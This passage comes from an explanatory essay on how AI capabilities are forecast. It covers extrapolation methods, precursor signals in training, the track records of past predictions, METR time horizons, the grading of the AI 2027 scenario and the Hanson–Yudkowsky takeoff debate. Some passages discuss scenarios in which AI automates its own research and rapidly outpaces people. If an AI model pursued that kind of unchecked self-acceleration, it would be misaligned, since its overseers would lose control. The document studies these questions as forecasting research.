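score on a new task = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*v* + *w* × general capability)).

The constants *a* and *b* differ between families, since they describe how efficiently a developer turns computing power into capability. The constants *v* and *w* depend on the task and are the same for every family. The second formula gives an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then climbs and levels off. Dozens of models can provide data points along the slope.

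Ruan's group fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict how 30 stronger ones would perform. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate even though the weaker models did badly on these tasks, and they were much better than predictions from computing power alone. In May 2024 the group also published its formulas as predictions for models that did not yet exist. By September it had checked them against 20 new models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and reported that the predictions were again accurate.

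They also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from curves fitted only to weaker models. But the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it could only be made once GPT-4 existed. Forecasting how a model will perform before it is trained also requires predicting its general capability from the computing power its developer plans to use, which adds another error. The method is most useful just after a model is finished, when a few cheap tests can indicate how it will do on expensive ones. It also depends on the new task drawing on the same mixture of abilities as the old tests.

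### Training a small model on the task

Extrapolation is hardest when every available model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to make the rise above chance happen early by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage, than models that saw only a few examples in their prompt. The more examples they trained on, the earlier this happened.

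Snell's group fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, on different numbers of examples. They described each set of results with

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0),

where *L* is the model's original loss. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, and then rises in a straight line. They fitted a second formula for how *E* changes with the number of examples, and extended it down to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

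They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the more advanced copies of the small model to find out how early a forecast could succeed:

| Test | How much more computing power the ability needed than the most advanced model in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
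| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

One GSM8K forecast narrowly failed, although forecasts from points on either side of it succeeded. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their range is far shorter than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's programming forecast. But their task was harder, because OpenAI's small models could already solve the programming problems occasionally. Snell and colleagues also knew from larger models that all four abilities would appear, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

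Snell's group made one forecast that they could not check. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The group predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest existing one had 70 billion. The difference in loss between 70 and 325 billion parameters was only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 in loss could mean a very large error in the predicted size.

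### Watching for a precursor

The methods so far compare models, but an observer can also watch a single model during training for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reads "A", induction leads it to predict "B". Other researchers had already shown that induction relies on two kinds of attention head, the same kinds that Baherwani and colleagues saw form in Pythia. One attends to the previous token, and a later one does the copying. The second depends on the first, so the first can serve as an early sign of induction.

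Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. A rule raised an alarm when a measure of attention to the previous token passed a fixed value. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models gained the ability. A rule based on the training loss got the order right just as often, but its alarm came a median of only 50 steps before induction appeared, when the change was already under way.

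The rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe fixed this interval in advance and tested it on two new sets of ten models. Induction appeared within the interval in all ten wider models and in nine of the ten models trained on a different artificial language. The interval is 300 steps wide, while the original 30 models varied by 1,750 steps in when induction appeared, so watching the precursor gave a much more precise forecast than assuming every model would take the usual time.

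A warning system also has to avoid giving warnings when the ability will not develop. To test this, Howe trained models that could not develop induction, for example because their text contained no repetition. In the original language, the rule raised no false alarms. Howe then designed a language to cause them, in which attending to the previous token was useful even without repetition. The precursor formed in all ten models that could not develop induction, and the simple rule raised a false alarm for each.

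Howe repaired the rule by also requiring a slight improvement in the model's ability to copy at the same time. The combined rule raised no false alarms in ten blocked runs of the trap language. When induction did appear, the warning came a median of 1,900 steps earlier. But with only ten runs, a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

The delay between the alarm and the ability was not fixed at 975 steps either. When Howe halved the step size used in training, it became about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the time the ability took to appear. An alarm at step 10,000 would therefore suggest induction at about step 11,900. In a further test, the ability appeared within the range predicted from this pattern in all five runs, although nobody knows why the fraction is so stable.

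This is a preprint by a single author, and most of its evidence comes from tiny models, artificial languages and one ability with a known mechanism. Howe kept the advance predictions in a public code repository, not with an independent registry. Public models provide some support. In the OLMo-2 family, an early saved copy had the precursor but could not yet copy repeated patterns. But developers of the largest models have no blocked versions for measuring false alarms. Howe also notes that most abilities people worry about have no known precursor.

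### Abilities that the first tests miss

A model's test score depends partly on how the test is run, so a forecast of the score has to predict that too. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester can reword the question, include worked examples, let the model write out its reasoning, give it tools, allow it several attempts or train it further. A model that multiplies large numbers badly may get the right answers if it can run a short program, as the woman in Yudkowsky's dialogue could have done with pen and paper.

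Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a problem. If a model solves a programming problem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. This helps a user only if something, such as an automatic test, can pick out the correct program. Krajewski and colleagues found that the benefit followed a regular pattern. They fitted a formula to smaller training runs with up to 32 attempts per problem, and its predictions for larger runs or more attempts were off by about three percentage points on average.

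Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict accurately how well stronger ones would do on GSM8K when they wrote out their steps. The benefit of writing out steps grew considerably with capability. Sampling five such answers and taking the most common one also helped, but this benefit grew less. Researchers can therefore sometimes forecast the effect of a known technique, but not of one that hasn't been invented yet.

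Training after the first long stage can also change scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of published models. For each amount of computing power used in the first stage, they estimated a score that only about 2% of models would beat after further training. Models fresh from the first stage were close to this ceiling on tests of knowledge, but far below it on competition mathematics and following instructions. Tests given before further training would therefore have underestimated the scores models could reach much more in mathematics than in general knowledge.

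Zhang's group then checked whether a ceiling estimated in one period held for models released in the next, usually three months later. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the old ceiling was within two percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so models with the same computing power in initial training were getting better as developers improved their methods. A forecast that assumed fixed methods would have been too low. However, further training does not always add much. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after further training.

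An early test therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability, unless luck or memorised answers inflated the score. A model that solves 20% of a set of problems with a plain prompt might solve 25% or 90% under better conditions.

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability or teach a new one, and testers cannot always tell which has happened. Snell and colleagues leave open which explains their results. The patching experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests that a model can be nearly ready before it succeeds, but they changed its attention patterns directly instead of training it on examples. For someone assessing a danger, the amount of fine-tuning needed may matter more than whether the model already had the ability. Many users could fine-tune a model on a few hundred examples.

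### Abilities that nobody has named

Each of these methods requires someone to name the ability first, so none can forecast a particular ability that nobody has thought of testing. OpenAI needed programming problems to score, Ruan's group needed weaker models' results on the task it wanted to predict, Snell's group needed examples for fine-tuning, and Howe had to know which attention head to watch.

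Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same text to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if their designs differ. This finding, which Lourie and colleagues rely on, provides some indirect evidence about abilities outside the tests. If it extends to those abilities, an unexpected ability found in one model should also be present in others with the same training text and loss. An observer could then learn about a whole group of models by exploring one of them thoroughly. But this would not identify the new abilities of a model whose loss is lower than any before it.

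The strong correlation between scores on existing tests also suggests that a generally better model will be better at many things nobody has tested. But like a falling loss, the correlation doesn't show which abilities will improve enough to matter. It might also be weaker for abilities very unlike those already tested, since researchers chose the tests with familiar abilities in mind.

A general warning signal from inside the network would be more useful, because it might warn of a change before anyone knew what the change was. Howe tried one in experiments on grokking, the delayed improvement seen in some small networks. The signal needed no labelled examples of the task, and in early tests it appeared 34,200 steps before the ability did. In a stricter test, it also appeared in networks that never gained the ability. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

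The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called it an open question whether anyone could predict the new capabilities of new models, and how far in advance. Until someone can, observers will find many abilities that nobody has named only by exploring a finished model. Letting people with different interests try the model can reveal these abilities sooner, as the players of AI Dungeon showed by accident, but only after the model has them.

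## How accurate have forecasts of AI abilities been?

The methods just described are recent and work only for abilities that somebody can already test. People have been predicting what AI will do since the 1950s, mostly by judgement, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

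Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Programs now read some kinds of scan very well, but radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so even a correct forecast about reading scans would have been a poor guide to the future of the profession.

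### A contest on mathematics

Other forecasters have greatly underestimated progress. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. One question concerned MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, of which the best model at the time solved 6.9%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters had predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They also predicted 57% on the MMLU exam, where models reached about 68%. They slightly overestimated how well models would recognise images altered to fool them.

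Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too bold because they expected scores above 50% by 2025. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a forecast without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that scores in 2026 would be higher than the 2022 score of Google's Minerva model.

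Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. When progress comes in jumps, how accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on the exact date it is checked.

In the second year, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other people's. MATH scores reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and MMLU scores were slightly above the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In a separate tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on other subjects, at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH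 scores would exceed 55% by 2024. AI specialists expected higher scores. Two questions are too few to show who forecasts best, but the second year's results show that the first year's large error was avoidable.

### Failures that sceptics expected to last

The psychologist Gary Marcus has tested language models on everyday reasoning since before they were widely known. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2's continuation gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported giving GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world, and Marcus argued that researchers needed a different approach.

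Later language models answer both questions correctly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more definite prediction in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object moves.

Developers may have trained later models on famous examples like these, so success on the exact wording is weak evidence. A prediction Jessica Taylor made in 2023 provides a better test. She set a puzzle about arranging repeated words and predicted that by 2025 models might solve it, but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she concludes that she was wrong.

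Sceptics' broader complaint that models are unreliable has held up better than their examples of questions models couldn't answer. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no system would manage more than four of ten tasks by the end of that year. The tasks came from a bet he had made and included writing legal briefs without inventing cases. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

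Sceptics can also repeat this complaint too easily, because the forecast "AI will still make mistakes" will probably be true for as long as anyone uses AI. Marcus's forecast for 2025 deserves more credit because he gave a number and a date.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most of whom worked on AI or had studied it, predicted AI progress through the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

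| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
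| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted results well on two benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and reasonably well on two more. Their worst errors were about revenue and public opinion. Their revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure, which explains only part of that error. Forecasters who expected human-level machines soon were no more accurate than the others.

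The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but this may be partly because the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported checking 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and finding that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, below the 88% that forecasters predicted.

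Forecasts for 2026 were much too low on several measures. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scores his own and others' forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He says he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% a year before the deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by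 July.

Mathematics produced the largest error. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September 2026. Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, which Todd says could take years. In late November, the blogger Zvi's *AI #196* gave a second-hand account of another extraordinary claim, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium Prize problem, in a form that a computer can check. If either proof is correct, the researchers' median was almost 28 years too late.

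Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and specialists somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when company heads said something would take six months, it usually took six to 18 months. His choice of measures favours this conclusion, since benchmarks and revenue both rose quickly. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

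The heads of companies have made some bad forecasts. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That did not happen. Anthropic reported that 14 months later, in May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's own new code. Most of the predictions about 2025 in that collection were too high, but it may underrepresent people who expected little to happen within a year, because such forecasts seldom make headlines.

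Metaculus forecasters also pushed back their median date for "weakly general AI", from about 2026 in early 2023 to August 2028 by July 2026. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, including a particular kind of imitation game that nobody has staged for years. The later date may partly reflect doubts about when somebody will run that test. Even so, the shift is in the opposite direction from most errors in benchmark forecasts, which underestimated progress.

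### Steady totals and sudden benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A widely quoted score of 99.9% for Astra, from the same day, used a different harness, the program that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparison with earlier models, and even that is a rise from at most 0.5% in about six months.

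Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose just as quickly. The best score on the original July 2025 set of 50 problems was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, replaced the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved.

The corrections explain little of this rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to score on, a model that solved two or three of the remaining 29 would have scored only 7% to 10% on those 29.

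Over the same period, Epoch's Capabilities Index rose fairly steadily. The index combines results from many benchmarks, and its highest value went from 142 in December 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year, faster than before. To build the index, it gives each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d*, and fits them so that approximately

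score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*(*c* − *d*)),

where *s* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve.

This is the same S-shaped curve that Ruan's group used to compare public models, and it shows how a steady index can go with sudden benchmark results. Take *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 160, purely for illustration:

| Capability | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 142 | 0.5% |
| 150 | 5% |
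| 155 | 18% |
| 160 | 50% |
| 167 | 89% |

The model with a capability of 150 is a real improvement on the one at 142, but its benchmark score is still close to zero, so an observer who looks only at the benchmark would see little of that progress. By a capability of 167, the test is nearly solved. Todd admits to this sort of mistake, saying he had not fully appreciated that an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

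Someone who relied on the index in 2024 could have predicted its 2026 value quite well, but they would also have needed to know how difficult each benchmark was to predict when models would solve it.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. The model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A horizon of an hour means that the model completes about half the tasks that take a person an hour, not that it works for an hour.

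According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extended that trend for another year would have expected

1 hour × 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The same calculation with a doubling time of four months, which is close to several recent estimates, gives eight hours. Extrapolating from different past years changed the forecast for one year ahead by more than a factor of two. Todd found that most forecasters expected the stricter 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April.

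The measure then became less reliable, because METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails a reasonable number of tasks, and the best models were completing nearly all of them. If a set contains only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success can move a model from two out of five to three out of five, which takes it across the 50% line. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Adding longer tasks is difficult because each one requires days of work by skilled people. METR had also corrected its statistical method in March, which reduced recent values by up to 20%.

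Forecasters might need to know more than the exact horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would allow an AI company to do without human programmers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that automatically marked tests favour tidy tasks. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completed much shorter research tasks than the charts implied. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart. This supports the sceptics on reliability, but the data may not show the longest tasks an AI could complete, because people at work choose which tasks to give it.

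### The scenario AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The scenario also contained many checkable claims about the period before then. Kokotajlo had a good record with this kind of forecast. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from a scenario he wrote in 2021. By its yearly counts, 19 were correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

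Kokotajlo and his co-authors later graded the new scenario themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, but its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. Averaging the predictions individually instead of in groups raises the overall figure to 75%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

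The 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. It was growing at 104% of the pace that the scenario's forecasting model should have produced.

Many readers somewhat misread the 2027 forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but had later medians, meaning they thought the event would probably come after 2027.

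The forecast dates became later during 2025, then earlier in spring 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automating a company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR later investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated in November that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

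Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Other forecasters also underestimated the speed-up. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Public models alone show no clear acceleration in the Epoch index after early 2026, but acceleration does appear when METR includes models that Anthropic has used but not released.

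Actual progress looked about a third slower than the scenario in early 2026 but, on one measure, was ahead of it by November. That measure is an uncertain estimate for one company, and Anthropic withheld parts of the analysis. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction in which the authors moved their date but gives the new date a chance of less than 50%. Naam's workplace data suggest the opposite. The scenario's most important claims are about 2027, so nobody can score them yet.

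### Hanson and Yudkowsky after 18 years

In the 2008 debate that included the dialogue about early humans, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen on the way to very capable AI. Some of their predictions can now be checked.

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson found it promising, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Language models have since surpassed it without its database. Hanson also thought that detailed copies of human brains running on computers were slightly more likely than programmed AI to come first. AI has advanced enormously since then, and such copies still seem far away.

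Hanson was right about how AI improvements would spread. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them, because designs varied too much for other systems to use them. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries, and developers to share what worked. Most leading models now use some form of transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. No company has pulled far ahead, either. *AI 2027* described a leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but AI Futures Project estimated that the real lead in 2025 was two months or less.

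Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson later credited most progress to cheaper hardware and many small contributions. The growth of AI since 2012 has depended on vast increases in computing power, as one would expect from Hanson's view. Nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop couldn't run such a mind, but anyone who had planned around Yudkowsky's guess would have misjudged where progress would come from.

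The evidence is more mixed on whether AI would need the knowledge people had accumulated. Hanson thought this knowledge would matter greatly, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without much of it. AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view, because in 2017 it learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Language models are much more general, and they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which favours Hanson. Yet a single, fairly simple design lets them do many different things, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence, though he did not clearly predict it in 2008.

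Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. Nothing like this has happened. Progress has come from large companies using huge amounts of equipment, and rivals have repeatedly caught up, much as Hanson expected. But if METR is right about Anthropic, AI has begun to speed up its own development, which is the feedback Yudkowsky thought would be decisive.

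## Is training an AI system enough like evolution for the comparison to hold?

Natural selection and gradient descent both build complicated things through many small changes, and both have produced abilities that nobody planned. They differ in most other ways. In some respects, AI development is closer to a third process, human culture, than to natural selection.

| | Natural selection | Human culture | AI development |
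|---|---|---|---|
| What it favours | Leaving more offspring | Ideas that people find useful, true or attractive | Low loss at first, then good results on chosen tasks |
| What the next generation receives | Genes | Skills, records and tools | Text, code, training methods and sometimes weights |
| How long a round takes | About 20 years in humans | Minutes to a lifetime | Seconds for a training step, months for a new model |
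| Who can copy an improvement | Descendants, with rare exceptions | Anyone who sees it or reads about it | Any developer who learns how it works |
| Who is watching | Nobody | People, who sometimes correct mistakes | Developers, who can test saved copies and stop the training |

Each step of gradient descent also uses far more information than a generation of natural selection, because the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A rabbit's early death doesn't show which of its thousands of genes was at fault, so a helpful mutation spreads only because slightly more of its carriers survive, generation after generation.

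Paul Christiano, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson have each argued that one of these differences affects how suddenly new abilities appear.

### Abilities that natural selection did not favour

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI will become useful gradually, because developers will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. Human evolution looks like a counterexample. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the argument that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, though little evolutionary time separates them. This suggests a sudden change in what intelligence achieved, even if intelligence itself changed gradually.

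Christiano's answer, quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that chimpanzees were under little selection for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities help a group enormously, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. Selection also can't favour a trait that will help only distant descendants. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science could therefore have been available for a long time without being selected. Once such traits began to benefit the individuals who had them, human abilities rose abruptly.

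Developers want useful systems from the start, so if a simple change makes an AI much more useful, Christiano expects them to adopt it early, while the rest of the system is still weak. Something similar happens with ordinary products. Racing bicycles get lighter gradually because their makers compete on weight, while a garden bench may lose half its weight at once when its maker switches from iron to plastic to save money.

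In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky replied that natural selection did find humans, whatever it was selecting for, and did so by adding fairly few genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's way of life. Brains selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant. So there are designs in which a small change brings abilities in many fields at once, and Christiano's explanation of the timing doesn't change that.

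Yudkowsky also denied that a nearly complete design must have nearly the same effect as the complete one. He argued that no digital currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had launched a year earlier and carried 10% as many transactions, and that AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go while relying mostly on existing techniques. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break in Go. He would have measured playing strength against research spending, and allowed for the change from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. He expected fewer surprises of this kind once a whole industry was spending heavily on the same problem.

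Yudkowsky's reply makes it plausible that such designs exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will come upon one suddenly. He accepted that gradient descent might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

The two also discussed programming assistants, which have since provided a partial test of their views. When OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, was new in 2021, Yudkowsky thought it had appeared at a surprisingly high level and expected further jumps. Christiano thought it was still almost useless, and predicted a series of slightly better assistants that would eventually speed up programming a great deal. Programming assistants have since improved through many versions, and METR's time horizons rose from minutes to hours along a fairly regular curve. This fits Christiano's description better, though it doesn't clearly conflict with anything Yudkowsky predicted.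 Christiano also expected AI to move slowly through the range of human performance on many tasks. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, however, the best models' scores rose from almost zero to well over 50% in about six months.

### Could developers overlook something simple?

Christiano's argument requires developers to find simple, powerful changes before their systems are otherwise very capable. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all such changes. Its main example of a neglected change is neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. It also asks whether someone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. A reply to the essay, titled *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, points out that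 simple, powerful changes to chimpanzees very probably existed, since humans evolved. The disagreement is about whether developers would miss the equivalent changes to AI.

Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can study people and try to reproduce what they find. But they don't choose most of a model's abilities directly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that this would lead to other skills. During that stage of training, the ability to write computer code was a side effect, much as the ability to do science was a side effect of natural selection in early humans. Christiano accepted that this happens within a single training run, but thought it wasn't true of the field as a whole, because developers notice which methods produce useful systems and adopt them. The distinction is fair, but it only covers abilities that somebody thinks to test.

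An idea may also have a bigger effect if developers discover it late, depending on how it interacts with computing power. Suppose a new method saves a fixed 100 units of computing. It will help a developer who has 100 units a great deal, but one who has 10,000 will gain little. If the method instead makes every unit twice as effective, it gives the first developer the equivalent of 100 extra units and the second 10,000. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* tentatively suggests that AI has been moving from the first situation towards the second, as researchers rely less on specialist knowledge and more on general methods that use a lot of computing.

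People can make the effects of AI more gradual by doing the parts of a job that it can't. A program that drafts contracts but gets one clause in ten wrong is still useful to a lawyer who checks them. A wild animal gets no such help, and may die if it lacks a single vital ability. This is a good reason to expect AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly than its ability to work alone.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

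Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff is quite fast by ordinary standards. It requires the world economy to double over some period of four years before it first doubles in a single year. A comment headed *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures look like this:

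| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

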